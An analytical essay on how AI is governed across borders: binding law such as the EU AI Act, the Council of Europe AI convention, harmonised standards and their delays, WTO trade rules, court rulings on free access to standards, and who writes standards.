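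Not every binding law has such sanctions. In South Korea, a business that breaks the rules on high-impact AI pays a fine only if it then ignores a corrective order. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 30 million won (about $20,000), which is 0.003% of annual revenue for a firm at the 1 trillion won threshold. A company that size might comply out of respect for the law or concern for its customers, but it is unlikely to do so to avoid the fine.

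Fines go to the state, so people who suffer harm need another remedy. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the Commission's proposal for giving individuals no way to complain to a regulator. Legislators later added a right to complain and, for some decisions based on high-risk systems, a right to an explanation. An applicant who learns why a tool rejected her has a better chance of proving discrimination.

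The Act itself does not entitle her to compensation, but other laws may. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a defective product from a manufacturer outside the EU injures someone, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The victim can then sue in a local court without having to enforce the judgment abroad. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination alone, so the rejected applicant would have to rely on equality law.

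### Who should decide what is fair

Some seemingly technical questions are about rights. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A tool that accepted every qualified applicant and no one else would accept 50% of the men and 20% of the women. To accept 35% of each group, it would have to reject 15 qualified men and accept 15 unqualified women. Engineers can measure how well a tool meets either idea of fairness, but they can't determine by measurement which one an employer should follow.

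Supporters of binding law want elected representatives to make that choice, because voters can remove them and courts can review what they enact, while Mueller and Yoo are content to leave it to a standards body. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to relying on standards bodies even within the EU. They warned that the AI Act would leave much of the real rule-making to CEN and CENELEC, private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights, whose standards the European Parliament cannot veto.

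Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt developed the objection in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). A standards committee lacks a democratic mandate to answer hard moral questions, but if it writes down only what its members already agree on, developers or users end up answering them. The three scholars suggest that standards should instead require developers to disclose the information that others need to judge a system.

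This is a strong argument against letting committees settle questions of rights, though it also applies to the AI Act, which relies on them. The argument is weaker across borders. A Kenyan can't vote for the European Parliament, so when a company applies the EU's idea of fairness worldwide, she lives with a choice made by other people's representatives. She may still prefer that to a choice made by the company. If Kenya's parliament passed a similar law, she would have both the protection and a say in it.

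### A treaty between governments

A treaty could provide both in many countries at once. Each state decides whether to join, then enforces the agreed rules on its own territory, which avoids the main weakness of extraterritorial law. A regulator in Nairobi would have less need to pursue a developer in California if the United States had a treaty duty to regulate that developer at home.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. States that join must adopt measures on matters such as transparency, equality and accountability. They must assess and reduce AI's risks and, where their human rights obligations require it, provide effective remedies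 for people whose rights AI violates. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or moratorium.

The convention sets much stricter rules for governments than for companies. States must apply it to public authorities and to private actors acting on behalf of those authorities. For other private actors, a state may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures" of its own. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it. The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. States report their progress to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably but cannot impose fines.

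The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, and no EU country has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine. China, India and Brazil have not signed.

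This record supports the complaint that treaties are slow. Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty* reports that drafting took about two years, and that the Council of Europe first explored the idea five years before adopting the text in May 2024. Seven years after that first step, the convention binds nobody. Supporters can fairly reply that private standards take time too, as the EU found when its standards for high-risk systems ran late.

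The convention also offers some evidence that national differences need not stall a treaty. States with very different legal systems agreed on a text, largely because the clause on companies let each choose its own approach. The EU has declared that it will meet its obligations on private actors through the AI Act. Norway will apply the convention's principles directly to private actors, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The negotiators avoided deadlock but gave up much of the uniformity that would help a firm working in several countries.

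Defenders of treaties see such an agreement as a first step, and the convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. They can point to the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which contained few firm commitments. Two years later, governments added the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. But a small number of companies made most of those chemicals, and substitutes were within reach. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join, and the AI convention has no comparable penalty.

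## The case for standards written into law

A law can require a recruitment tool to be accurate without specifying how accurate, on what data or by which test. Legislators rarely know enough to specify these, so supporters of the third view want them to set the goal and the penalty and leave the technical details to a standards body. Firms that follow the standard then gain some legal advantage.

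Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend this division of work and propose a machine-readable label that would report an AI system's bias, energy use and data sources in the same format everywhere, even if countries set different limits. Their precedent is the GDPR. They credit ISO 27001, an information security standard, with turning the GDPR's general duties into routines that firms could carry out and audit. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security, while an AI label would have to describe how a model behaves, which can change with an unfamiliar prompt.

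Under this arrangement, a standard's text can come from one place and its legal force from another. If Brazil, Canada and Japan all cited the same published test for medical AI, each could still choose its own pass mark and penalty.

### How a law gives a standard force

The EU usually ties standards to law through the presumption of conformity, which a harmonised standard carries once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the regulator, who must show that a firm's AI system falls short. A firm may prove compliance without following the standard, but then it has to build the whole case itself. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not carry this presumption.

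A cited standard can also save a firm the cost of an outside assessor. Some EU product laws let manufacturers check their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) revised a matching condition in the AI Act. Under the revised condition, a manufacturer that puts high-risk AI into such a product may do its own assessment only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or an official substitute, for all the Act's technical requirements.

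Some American states instead offer firms a defence in court. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 series.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, has a similar clause for AI, but it protects firms less than the phrase "NIST safe harbour" suggests. The Act bans developing or deploying AI with certain harmful aims, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging self-harm, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A firm avoids liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including user feedback and adversarial testing. Only a firm that finds the violation through an internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative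 AI or another recognised risk framework. The Act does not name ISO/IEC 42001, though that standard would probably qualify. A firm that followed NIST's guidance faithfully but first heard of the violation from the attorney general could not use this defence, although it would have 60 days to fix the violation before the state could sue.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It gave a defence to firms that found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Nobody ever used the defence, because legislators postponed the Act to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that applies from January 2027 and has no such defence. Firms that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 with Colorado in mind can still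 show their certificates to customers elsewhere, but they have lost the legal benefit they expected.

Incorporation by reference goes further than a defence. A legislature or regulator cites the standard in a binding rule, and anyone subject to the rule must then follow the standard. In 2008 the US Congress did this with a toy safety standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. A factory in Vietnam that exports toys to the United States has to meet that standard, just as an American factory does.

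The drafters of such a rule have to decide what happens when the standard changes. US federal agencies normally cite one edition, and a later edition has no legal force until the agency amends its rule. This keeps control with the agency but can leave an old text in force for years, a serious drawback in AI. For toys, Congress instead made each new version of the ASTM standard binding after 180 days unless the federal regulator rejects it. This keeps the law current, but a private committee can change what the law requires, and the regulator has to act to stop it.

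Governments can also require their suppliers to meet standards. Wasi and colleagues favour this approach and cite the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An American executive order of 2021 and later purchasing rules made it a common requirement for suppliers without a treaty or a general duty on the software industry. A foreign company that wanted federal contracts had the same reason to comply as an American one. But a government can change its purchasing rules quickly. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide rules on software security that it had issued under the order and let each agency decide what to ask for. Purchasing rules also don't apply to firms that don't sell to the government.

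Courts can give a standard some force without legislation. When someone sues a developer for negligence, the court asks whether the developer took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful developers do. Whether the developer followed it can help either side, but does not settle the case. The leading American authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Following a weak AI standard would therefore not protect a developer who could easily have done more. A judge can consult a foreign or international standard as readily as a domestic one, but only after someone has suffered harm and brought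 a claim.

### What world trade law adds

If every country gave legal force to its own standards, the result would be the patchwork of rules that shared standards are meant to avoid. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) limits this. Under Article 2.4, a member that needs a technical regulation must use relevant international standards "as a basis" for it, if they exist or are nearly complete. The member may depart from them where, for example, climate, geography or a fundamental technological problem would make them ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, such as protecting health or preventing deception. If a member's regulation follows an international standard for such an objective, it is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

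*EC–Sardines*, decided on appeal in 2002, showed that this duty can defeat a law. An EU regulation reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. Peru sold a different species, which an international food standard allowed it to call "sardines" with a qualifier, such as the name of the country. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the EU's rule could not be based on the standard because it contradicted it. It also held that Peru, as the complainant, had to prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate. Peru did so, partly because the evidence did not show that European consumers used the word for only one species.

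The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles for developing such standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. The Appellate Body relied on the openness principle in *US–Tuna II* in 2012. Mexico had challenged the American conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe" and argued that the United States should have used the definition in a regional agreement on dolphin conservation. The Appellate Body disagreed because a body that sets international standards must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, and new countries could join the regional agreement only by invitation. Mexico won on a separate claim of discrimination, and the United States later changed its rules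 and satisfied the WTO.

In the tuna case, producers could sell tuna in the United States without the label, but the Appellate Body still treated the labelling conditions as a mandatory technical regulation because producers had to meet them to make any claim about dolphins. If a government controlled every use of the words "safe AI", its apparently voluntary scheme might come under Article 2.4 as well.

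National bodies from every WTO member can apply to join ISO and IEC, so their AI standards have a good claim to count as international standards. Those of a club of leading developers, such as the Frontier Model Forum, would almost certainly not qualify. The answer is less clear for IEEE and the IETF, which individuals anywhere can join. The United States has long argued that any body can produce international standards if it follows the six principles, but EU law recognises only ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, as international standards bodies.

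Much of the AI industry falls outside these rules, because the TBT Agreement covers only goods and the ways of producing them. It applies to a surgical robot or a car with AI inside. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT committee in 2021, which suggests that it expected the agreement to matter for at least some AI products. A chatbot that a customer in Chile reaches through a server in Oregon is more likely to be a service, and WTO members have never settled how to classify software that a customer downloads. Services come under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which has no equivalent of Article 2.4. In sectors that a member has agreed to open, its technical standards must not undermine that commitment, and a WTO panel judging whether they do takes into account any international standards the member applies. Government purchasing specifications are also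 outside the TBT Agreement and come under a separate agreement that many WTO members have not joined.

Enforcement is also weak. Only a government can bring a case, and since late 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals. A government that loses before a panel can leave the case unresolved by appealing, unless both sides have agreed to another form of appeal. Article 2.4 therefore works mostly in negotiations, where trade officials can cite it against a draft law.

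The EU has already prepared its answer to that argument. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission told CEN and CENELEC not to base standards for the AI Act on ISO or IEC texts unless these were compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. It found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules because the standard has different goals and definitions. The TBT Agreement's code of practice allows standards bodies to depart from an international standard that gives insufficient protection. The EU would have a respectable case, but a country that sees "different goals" as protectionism could contest it.

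### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard begins when the Commission sends a formal request to the standards bodies, which may refuse it. The Commission sent its first request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. It asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The two bodies accepted and gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its members come from companies, universities and civil society groups in more than 20 countries, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings to check that drafts match the Act, but do not write the text.

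EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. Providers outside Europe can use it on the same terms as European ones. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, the draft was meant for organisations "of any size or location" that supply AI systems to the EU.

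CEN and CENELEC opened the draft to public enquiry on 30 October 2025. During an enquiry, the national standards bodies collect comments from anyone interested and vote on the text. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a final vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and published it, but this did not yet give firms a presumption of conformity, because the Commission still had to compare the text with the Act. The Commission then cited EN 18286 in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which, as Digital Policy Alert notes, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. That was almost three and a half years after the first request.

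A firm that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its system is accurate, secure and properly supervised. It may not even get a presumption of conformity on quality management, because Article 40 of the AI Act attaches that presumption to the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, and the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. However, the 2026 amendments refer to a presumption that covers both groups of duties, and the Commission is unlikely to have cited the standard if it thought the citation had no effect. Regulators will probably accept the presumption, but no court can have tested it, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

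### How late standards delayed the law

The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, to give firms more than a year to prepare. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays, and in April 2025 they told Euronews that the work would probably continue into 2026 (Kroet, 2025).

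Article 1 of the Commission's second request, adopted on 23 June, set the next deadline at 31 August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, also puts it in August 2025, but slides from the standards bodies in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) wrongly put it in August 2026. The request gave the two bodies ten weeks to finish work that they had already said would take until the following year, and they missed this deadline too.

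The slides attribute the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the bodies' technical boards took emergency measures in October 2025. They asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed the committee to skip the final vote on a standard that did well at the enquiry stage and leave any comments for the next edition. This should save time, but it gives up some of the broad agreement that is supposed to justify relying on standards bodies.

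Meanwhile, the Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Under its plan, they would have applied some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on a fixed date if that came sooner. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept only the fixed dates. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, a delay of sixteen months. They apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

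The Parliament's briefing gives 29 May 2026 as the date legislators adopted these amendments, but Regulation 2026/1744 dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original rules would have started to apply.

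Late standards were one important reason for the postponement. The regulation's preamble also cites missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, and the amendments were part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of EU rules on business. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo complains that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time" and that the changes were mostly cosmetic.

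Some effects of the delay will outlast it, because each month of postponement lets more systems qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system already on the EU market when the rules start to apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly, and its provider can keep selling new units of the same model. A developer that releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore sell it for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

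### Whether law has to wait for private bodies

Critics of this arrangement can now point to a law that began late partly because private committees had not finished their work. A company that dislikes a rule has some reason to prolong a committee's discussion, although the standards bodies give a more ordinary explanation for the delay.

But legislators did not have to wait for standards, because the AI Act does not make a provider's duties conditional on them. Firms could have documented their own methods of complying, though that would have been expensive, particularly for small firms, and regulators in 27 countries might have judged the same evidence differently. Legislators decided that these problems were worse than a delay. They also rejected the Commission's flexible start date, so another late standard cannot postpone the rules again unless legislators pass another law.

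The Act also provides a fallback. The European Commission's *Article 41* lets the Commission write "common specifications", which give firms the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. The Commission must consult an advisory forum and put the draft to a committee of national governments. A provider that chooses another method must justify it as at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specification.

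The Commission cannot easily use this power when a standard is merely late. A missed deadline meets one of the conditions, but the Commission must also expect that no suitable standard will be cited within a reasonable period. That condition is hard to meet as long as the committee can promise a text next year. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) adds that the Commission should first consider whether technical complexity explains the delay. In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Kroet (2025) that it might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were late. But MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials later told EU lawmakers they were not considering common specifications.

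The Commission has preferred to influence the committees from within. Hennessy and Mügge used documents, events and interviews to study its dealings with standards bodies in *European standardization in flux*. They found that it had, by its own admission, intervened in AI standards to an exceptional degree, and that it had taken an active part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They conclude that the EU has strong means of control but may damage the legitimacy of European standards by using them. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

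Closer control makes the standards more accountable to the EU, but it could make them less attractive elsewhere. A ministry in Jakarta might accept a text that engineers from many countries agreed on but hesitate over one that Commission officials shaped to fit a European law. This drawback would be greater for common specifications, since the Commission would write them itself.

The Commission may still need to write specifications itself. In October 2026, all the standards it had requested from CEN and CENELEC except EN 18286 were still in development, and the request expires on 28 February 2027. If the remaining standards are not ready soon afterwards, the Commission will have only a few months to draft specifications, consult on them and win a vote before the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

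## Who can read AI standards and who writes them

When the European Commission cites a harmonised standard such as EN 18286, the Official Journal prints the standard's reference but not its text. National standards bodies hold the text and usually sell it. It is also hard to find out who wrote it, because the drafting committee keeps its experts' affiliations confidential. But the argument that private standards cross borders better than law depends on anyone being allowed to read a standard for free and help write it, and few AI standards meet both conditions.

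### How open the main bodies are

| Body | Who may take part | Who decides | What the text costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint, plus liaison organisations | National bodies, with one vote each | Most texts are for sale; ISO/IEC 42001 costs about 200 Swiss francs |
| CEN-CENELEC | Experts whom national bodies in 34 countries appoint, plus partner organisations | National bodies, in a weighted vote | Most texts are for sale; some harmonised standards are free to read online |
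| IEEE | Anyone, in most working groups | Members of the IEEE Standards Association, and others who pay a fee for each ballot | Most texts are for sale; several on AI ethics are free |
| ETSI | Member organisations, which pay according to their size | Members, except that national bodies vote on full European standards | Free |
| IETF | Anyone | Nobody votes formally; chairs judge whether there is rough consensus and a steering group approves the text | Free |
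| C2PA | Member organisations | A steering committee of leading members | Free |

Only the IETF clearly meets both conditions. As Mueller and Yoo note, anyone may join its mailing lists or attend its three meetings a year, although there is a fee for the meetings. But the IETF writes very little about AI. In 2025 it set up a working group on a signal that website owners can use to say whether AI developers may use their pages. The signal is useful, but it does not help a hospital judge whether a diagnostic model is safe.

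IEEE publishes free standards on AI ethics. An engineer in Lagos can join a working group and read the finished text without paying, but must be a member or pay a fee to vote in the final ballot. ETSI and C2PA also publish their standards for free, but their member organisations write them.

ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC texts dominate the debate over AI management and the AI Act. An individual normally takes part in writing them through a national committee, on terms that vary by country. The British Standards Institution (BSI) does not charge its committee members, while DIN, its German counterpart, asks most of its committee members for an annual contribution. Someone whose national body does not follow the AI work has no obvious way to take part.

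Two hundred francs is a small sum for a company about to spend thousands on certification. It matters more to a journalist or trade union that only wants to check what a certificate means, particularly since standards often refer to other standards that cost extra.

### Three European rulings on free access

The EU's Court of Justice has gradually opened up some of these texts. The *James Elliott* case of 2016 concerned a youth centre in Dublin whose builder blamed damage to the building on crushed stone from its supplier. The builder relied on a harmonised standard for such stone, which applied to the contract through its Irish version. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private body had written. The Court of Justice said it could, because the legal effects of a harmonised standard make it part of EU law. It did not have to decide whether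 the public could read the standard for free or whether copyright protected it.

In 2018 two non-profit campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org from the US and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for access to four standards that supported EU rules on toys and chemicals. Buying them would have cost nearly €1,200, according to CircleID's *A Landmark Standards Human Rights Judgment* (2024). The Commission refused to release them, to protect CEN's commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal.

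On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. *Is it really all about the money?* (Kanevskaia, 2024) explains the Court's reasoning. Harmonised standards are officially voluntary, but cost and administrative difficulty often prevent firms from proving compliance in any other way. The standards can also determine people's rights and duties. The Court therefore found that the rule of law created an overriding public interest in disclosure.

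Advocate General Medina, who advised the Court on the case, had suggested abolishing copyright in harmonised standards. The Court left that question open and did not say who should publish the texts or how. Kroet reported that the campaigners' lawyers expected "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", while CEN and CENELEC said their copyright was not in question.

The third case, *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-155/24), extended free access to ISO standards. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide from cigarettes and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods, which the Official Journal never published. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted regulators to use another method, and a Dutch court had agreed that the ISO method ignored how smokers' fingers and lips block part of the filter.

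The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release of 21 April, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), states that anyone checking whether cigarettes comply must have free access to the ISO standards, and that the EU must bear the cost, particularly where intellectual property rights protect them. But the foundation had already seen the official texts, so it could not use their absence from the Official Journal to demand a different test, as the operative part in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) makes clear.

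The Court again avoided the copyright question. In its remark about costs, it assumed that some standards are protected by copyright, but it did not settle whether the standards in this case were. CEN and CENELEC welcomed the judgment and said that it left copyright untouched.

The ruling covers AI standards only in part. *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) reported that ISO might have to make many standards free. But ISO can go on selling ISO/IEC 42001, because the AI Act does not require anyone to use it and the Commission has rejected it as a basis for the Act's quality management rules. EN 18286 should be free to read now that the Commission has cited it. None of the three rulings decides whether an ISO text must also be free when a cited standard refers readers to it for a definition or a test method.

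In December 2024, ISO and IEC asked the General Court to annul the Commission's September decision to release their standards to people who asked for them (case T-631/24). *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025), in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets out their arguments. They say that the March 2024 judgment covered only harmonised standards, that the Commission took their property without fair compensation, and that it ignored the EU's obligations under world trade law. They also object that the Commission would give the texts to anyone in the world, including people not subject to EU law.

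The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet. The cigarette judgment weakens the first argument wherever EU law refers to an ISO standard, though it may help the claim for compensation. If ISO and IEC lose, a developer in Jakarta could get some texts from the EU for free that ISO would charge for.

### What free access means in practice

Standards bodies have read the rulings narrowly. *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, by KAN, a German organisation for occupational safety in standards, reports that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for 24,982 European standards in early 2026, of which 3,614 were harmonised. DIN offers 446 of the harmonised standards, about 12%, for free. People can read them online but need a paid licence to download or print them. A compliance officer can look up a clause this way but cannot load the standard into her company's software, which KAN says many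 firms now want to do. It is debatable whether this is the "effective" access that the Court required.

American judges have dealt with copyright more directly. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that anyone could copy a private building code, as law, once two Texas towns had enacted it. In 2023 another appeals court allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards that federal agencies had incorporated into their rules, because such non-commercial copying was fair use. KAN reports that in April 2026 a third court, in Philadelphia, sided with UpCodes, a service that publishes building codes, against the standards body ASTM. KAN describes this as the loss of most of the copyright, but it also says that the court relied on fair use, which permits the particular copying while leaving the copyright in place.

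An American website can therefore republish some incorporated standards in full, and a reader in any country can download them. Someone who obtains a standard from the European Commission has no right to republish it. In both systems, though, the public gained access because a government had given the standard legal effect. A standard that firms adopt by choice can remain behind a paywall indefinitely. Territorial law has opened texts that the standards bodies kept closed, which is awkward for supporters of open private standards.

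### Who would pay

Standards bodies have to pay for secretariats, meetings, translation and revision, although the experts' employers usually pay them. CEN and CENELEC warn that free access threatens their ability to cover these costs. Kanevskaia cites earlier research suggesting that they overstate the danger, since CEN earns only about 4.6% of its income from selling harmonised standards. The danger is probably greater for CEN's national members, which do the selling. DIN's publishing arm told KAN that the ruling had not yet hurt its finances, but attributed this partly to the limits on access.

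Several standards bodies had already found sources of income besides selling standards. KAN notes that BSI and its French and Spanish counterparts now rely on certification, test marks and training. DIN stays out of certification to protect its neutrality and is trying sponsorship, in which a ministry or an industry association pays to make a standard free for everyone to read. Slovenia uses taxes to make harmonised standards free.

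These arrangements can make a standard easier to access but harder to influence. ETSI's text is free because its members pay to belong, so writers bear part of the cost instead of readers. An industry association that sponsors a standard may expect a say in its contents. Public funding avoids charging readers or writers, but it gives the government some leverage over a body that is supposed to be independent.

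### Companies and civil society in the committee room

The best-documented dispute over authorship concerns JTC 21, the committee that writes European standards for the AI Act. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that about 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The group complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The European Commission responded by citing a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

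The two figures may not conflict, because the campaigners counted consultants with companies, while a self-employed consultant might have answered the survey as an independent. Outsiders cannot check this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission says it cannot see the experts' other affiliations either. The code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC meetings also forbids participants from revealing who said what without consent, unless the official minutes record it.

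Counting experts is a crude way to measure influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the work on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental group ECOS seems mostly to observe.

The EU pays for much of this participation. The Commission says its grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, but the money covers all their standards work, from machinery to AI. A large developer can assign several specialists to AI alone. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, the cost of taking part and a shortage of skills still hold these organisations back. Only the national bodies can vote on the final text.

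The Commission considers a large role for industry acceptable because companies have the expertise and will have to use the standards. It also refuses to release minutes and working papers. It argues that the 2024 judgment covers only standards it has already cited, because drafts have no legal effect, and that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has made most of its choices, and outsiders cannot see who argued for those choices.

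The ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not persuaded that the law was so clear. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards' substance before it approves them. But she suggested several ways for it to encourage more open procedures, which her office publicised on 27 November. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit.

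Mueller and Yoo answer such complaints by saying that companies lobby legislatures too. The AI Act is an example. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, and the final Act did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default. But the public learned of that lobbying because EU rules on access to documents required the Commission to release OpenAI's paper. Nobody can yet use those rules to find out what a company proposed in JTC 21, so even if companies influence laws and standards equally, their influence on standards is harder to detect.

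Many of the proposed remedies aim to narrow this gap. In a consultation on reforming the EU's standardisation rules, KAN (2025) called for free participation and freely available documents. It also supported the Commission's ideas of guaranteeing affected groups a minimum level of participation and strengthening their voting rights. Stronger voting rights would help only organisations that can afford to attend, so funding probably has to come first. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, proposes taking some decisions away from committees. It calls for laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation, and for an independent check that new proposals do not give those bodies lawmaking power.

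In 2022 the European Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than organisations representing whole groups of stakeholders. The EU then amended its standardisation regulation so that national standards bodies make the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. This reduced the power of large companies, but also that of members from outside Europe.

### Participation from poorer countries

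A Kenyan expert who wants to influence an ISO standard needs a national body that has joined the committee, follows its drafts and can send people to meetings for years. ISO gives each full member one vote, so Kenya's counts as much as Germany's. Many smaller or poorer countries hold cheaper memberships with few or no voting rights. Even a full member may do little more than vote on a text others drafted if it has only one overworked official.

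The IETF lets anyone contribute by email for free, and Mueller and Yoo say that its participants have become more diverse. But contributors still need good English, specialist knowledge and an employer willing to pay for their time. Remote meetings and travel grants would help with some of this.

Legislation has an advantage here, but only within the jurisdiction that passes it. Countries that import the EU's rules have no say in writing them, so even limited influence in ISO may be better for them.

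### Governments and geopolitical rivalry

Western officials often worry that Chinese companies vote together in standards bodies. The usual example is from 2016, when engineers in 3GPP, the alliance that writes mobile network standards, had to choose an error-correcting code for 5G. Huawei and several American firms favoured different codes. Lenovo, also Chinese, first supported the American firms' code and later backed Huawei's for part of the system. When Chinese internet users accused Lenovo of disloyalty in 2018, its founder, Liu Chuanzhi, defended the company and called for Chinese firms to stand together.

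This is good evidence of public pressure on a Chinese company, but weaker evidence of coordinated voting, since Lenovo began on the other side. It also has little bearing on AI standards, because ISO and IEC vote by country, so China has one vote however many Chinese companies send experts. A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. A bloc of companies would have more effect in a body where companies vote for themselves. In ISO and IEC, China has more to gain from proposing projects, supplying experts and winning leadership posts, as other countries also try to do.

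Beijing directs China's work on international AI standards. *Small yards, big tents* (Kerry, 2024) describes a system in which ministries organise companies to do the technical work, and a 2021 strategy that promotes both international standards and Chinese interests. In 2024 the government set a target of helping to write more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for more work through ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union.

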